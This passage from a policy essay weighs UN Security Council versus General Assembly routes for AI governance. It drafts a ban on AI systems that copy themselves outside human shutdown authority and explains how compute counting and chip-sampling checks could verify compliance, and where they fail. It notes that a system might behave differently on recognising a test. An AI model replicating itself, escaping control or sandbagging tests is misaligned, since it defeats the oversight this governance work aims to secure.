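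Another argument for the Council is that small states on it can trade their votes for changes to a text. The five permanent members cannot adopt anything without the votes of four elected members, and any seven members can defeat a draft by abstaining. Small states have no such bargaining power in talks between Washington and Beijing, which may be the realistic alternative to the Council.

Countries that prefer the Assembly also have an advantage in numbers there. The Forum of Small States, an informal group that Singapore founded in 1992, has more than 100 members, a majority of the UN. In the Assembly, they can create a negotiation and write its rules. Larger developing countries also worry that accepting one Council law on technology would make the next one harder to refuse, and that the next might concern an industry in which they hope to compete.

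Most small states did not choose between the Council and the General Assembly in 2025. Uzbekistan said it had supported four Assembly resolutions on AI, and asked the Council to complement them by focusing on peace and security. Trinidad and Tobago asked the Council to share its expertise with the Assembly. Such requests are compatible with almost any division of labour between the two bodies, so sponsors of a Council resolution should not count them as support for Council legislation.

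### A worked example: a ban on AI that copies itself

Suppose a group of states drafts a resolution on autonomous replication, one of Guatemala's red lines, and models it on Resolution 1540. Autonomous replication is a reasonable red line to try first because no company wants to lose control of copies of its own product. A ban on recursive self-improvement would restrict research that leading companies want to do, and Resolution 1540 already covers part of the red line on weapons of mass destruction.

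The central sentence might read: *All states shall adopt and enforce laws that forbid any non-state actor to release, or recklessly fail to contain, an AI system that makes a working copy of itself which runs without the authority of an identifiable person able to shut it down.*

Each part settles a practical question:

- **"A working copy of itself."** Many AI agents consist of a small control program that sends requests to a large model in the developer's data centre. If only the control program spreads, the developer can stop every copy by switching off the model. The ban should therefore apply when the system copies the model as well. On this definition, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would count only if the agents had left models running there. Breaking in is already a crime under most countries' laws.
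- **"The authority of an identifiable person."** Permission from the computer's owner would be too weak a test, because cloud companies rent computers to anyone who pays. An agent with a stolen bank card could obtain that permission in minutes.
- **"Recklessly fail to contain."** Developers need to find out whether their systems can copy themselves, so the ban should allow tests on isolated machines. It would punish a developer that ran such a test carelessly and let a copy out.

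The hardest case is a model that its developer has published for anyone to download, because the developer cannot shut down the copies. The drafters could make each user responsible for their own copy, which would be hard to enforce, or treat publishing any model above a certain level of ability as reckless. The second option would end the free release of the strongest models, and developing countries that rely on them would have good reason to vote against it.

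Seven members of the 2026 Council could plausibly support a binding law on AI. Denmark, France and Greece signed the joint statement on AI in 2025, Latvia promised to treat the subject as urgent, Panama and Somalia asked for standards and monitoring, and the UK is the seventh. However, wanting attention to AI is a much weaker position than wanting a binding law. Even with all seven, the sponsors would need two more votes from Bahrain, China, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia and Pakistan to reach nine.

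Supporters of a Council process could probably find the votes. The Congolese minister said in the 2025 debate that her country wanted a digital system for tracing the minerals used in AI, and a paragraph on minerals in a resolution might win her government's vote. Pakistan would want a promise of access to technology.

Even with nine votes in favour, a permanent member could veto the draft. China might abstain, since its ambassador said in 2023 that people must be able to "press the pause button". The draft would let each state write its own law, which fits Russia's view that each state should decide on its own controls, but Russia also denies that AI in general is the Council's business. The US would be the most likely to veto, because the duty would fall mainly on American companies and the administration regards even dialogue on AI as a possible path to global governance. The draft would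 fail if governments kept the positions they held in late 2026.

Sponsors could argue to the US that it proposed resolution 1540 itself, that no foreign inspector would enter an American laboratory, and that the law would also bind Chinese developers. These are good arguments, but the US would probably agree sooner if an escaped AI system did serious damage there.

**What states would have to do.** If the resolution passed, each government would have to:

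1. make the prohibited act a crime, with penalties for companies as well as individuals
2. require large developers to test for self-copying before release, on isolated machines, and to keep the records
3. require cloud companies to identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power, and to shut down an unauthorised copy when told about it
4. name an authority to receive reports of incidents and warn other countries that a copy may have reached.

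The first report, due within six months, would contain the text of the laws, the authority's contact details, and the number of developers and data centres covered. Annual reports after that would list incidents, prosecutions, and any tests in which a system copied itself. A country with no developers could adopt a model law and report in a few pages. The duties would lapse after three years unless the Council renewed them, which would answer some of the complaints about permanent legislation.

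### Where checking would fail

A committee in New York could easily check whether a government had passed the law, but it would have much more trouble finding out whether anyone obeyed it.

The UN's most direct contribution to this problem is its Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI Models* (2025). The Board, a group of scientists who advise the Secretary-General, examines audits by people, safeguards built into software and hardware, and checks based on computing power. It considers the computing-power checks among the most promising. The Board wants methods that governments can trust and that protect secrets, and it discusses how to overcome resistance to them. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* adds that the brief is the scientists' own assessment, not the UN's official position.

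Checks based on computing power work because training a frontier model takes so much of it. An inspector who has counted the chips in a data centre can work out the most that they could have done:

*total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds*

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them at 40 per cent of capacity for 90 days. The total is about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. If an agreement banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the inspector would know that this centre alone could not have broken it in that time.

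The count does not show what the chips were used for. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a way to find out. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on. The developer would keep a record of its training runs, and inspectors would take a random sample of chips and check that the snapshots matched the record. Governments would also trace chips from the factory, so that nobody could build up a hidden stock. If a secret run used a fraction *f* of the chips and inspectors sampled *n* of them, their chance of picking at least one of those chips would be 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a run on 1 per cent of the chips, a sample of 300 gives a 95 per cent chance.

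Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that states could eventually combine six largely separate layers of checks, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. Rivals would then not need to trust any single method. But many of the tools did not yet exist or had not faced serious attempts to defeat them.

This research helps most with rules on large training runs and very little with the ban in the example. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on one server with eight large chips. If the country has a million such chips, and the server is somewhere inspectors are allowed to look, the same sample of 300 has roughly a one in 400 chance of including a chip that runs the escaped copy.

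The other checks have gaps as well:

- **Tests before release.** If a system copies itself in a test, the developer knows that it can. If it doesn't, the developer knows much less, because a cleverer test might have succeeded or the system might have behaved differently because it recognised the test. An outside regulator also has to rely on the developer's records.
- **Detection.** A cloud company may see only a customer who pays on time. The developer may not know that a copy has left.
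- **Attribution.** Investigators who seize a server can compare the model on it with known models. If it turns out to be a public one, thousands of people could have started it.
- **Government programmes.** The draft, like resolution 1540, covers only non-state actors. A company that built a self-copying system for its country's armed forces could claim to be acting for the state, and the committee would probably never hear about the project.
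- **Enforcement.** The committee could pass evidence of a violation to the Council, where a permanent member could protect its own company.

The law might still be worth having, because it would give regulators in many countries powers they lack and make it normal to report escapes. But it would not give the US and China the assurance about each other that Yoshua Bengio called for in 2025.

Any rule the sponsors chose would be hard either to pass or to verify. A cap on training runs would be the easiest to verify but the hardest to pass, because it would restrict what American and Chinese companies most want to do. A ban on helping terrorists make biological weapons would attract the most votes, but inspectors would have to know what users ask and what the systems answer to check it.

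### Four designs compared

A binding resolution is only one of the things that supporters could seek.

| Design | Membership | Legal force | Speed | Exposure to the veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal expert group | Experts from the Council's 15 members; attendance is voluntary | None | Weeks to set up; one on technology has met since November 2026 | None, though a permanent member can stay away or say little |
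| Council committee | All 15 Council members | Binding if its founding resolution imposes duties | Days or months once the permanent members agree | Full for any duties; disputed for the committee itself; any member can block daily work |
| Assembly working group | All 193 UN members | None | A majority can create it in one autumn session; results usually take years | None, but under a consensus rule every state can block |
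| Framework convention | States that choose to join | Binding on those states | About three years for the climate convention, from first talks to entry into force | None, but major powers can stay out |

The informal group has the least legal force but is the easiest to defend. Security Council Report describes an encouraging precedent in a group on protecting civilians, which the UK started in 2009 without a Council decision. The UN's humanitarian office briefs that group, mostly before the Council renews a mission's mandate, and over time members have paid more systematic attention to civilians in the texts they adopt. The technology group could also meet after a serious AI incident. If two governments were already accusing each other, Council members could hear both in an informal interactive dialogue, which does not put the dispute on the Council's agenda. This would give Singapore much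 of what it asked for in 2025, and no permanent member could veto it.

A committee makes sense only if it has duties to supervise. Without them, it would do the same work as the informal group, but creating it would involve a much bigger fight.

An Assembly working group is a better choice than the Council for drafting rules. Small states would have a vote, and the group's sponsors could extend its mandate to frontier AI that falls between the UN's civilian and military tracks. The sponsors should settle the voting rule in the founding resolution, even though some major powers would stay away if a majority could outvote them. If decisions required consensus, those powers would attend, but any of them could block the result, as Russia showed in Geneva.

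A framework convention is the only one of the four options that could bind states without giving anyone a veto, and its members could add inspections as verification technology improves. Its weakness is that, without the US and China, it would mostly govern countries that do not build frontier AI. It could still regulate data centres and cloud companies in the states that joined.

The Council is therefore a poor host for the main negotiation but a useful place to handle incidents. If the US and China accepted a narrow rule on private developers, in a treaty or between themselves, the Council could then extend it to every country, as it did in 2001 with parts of the treaty on terrorist financing.
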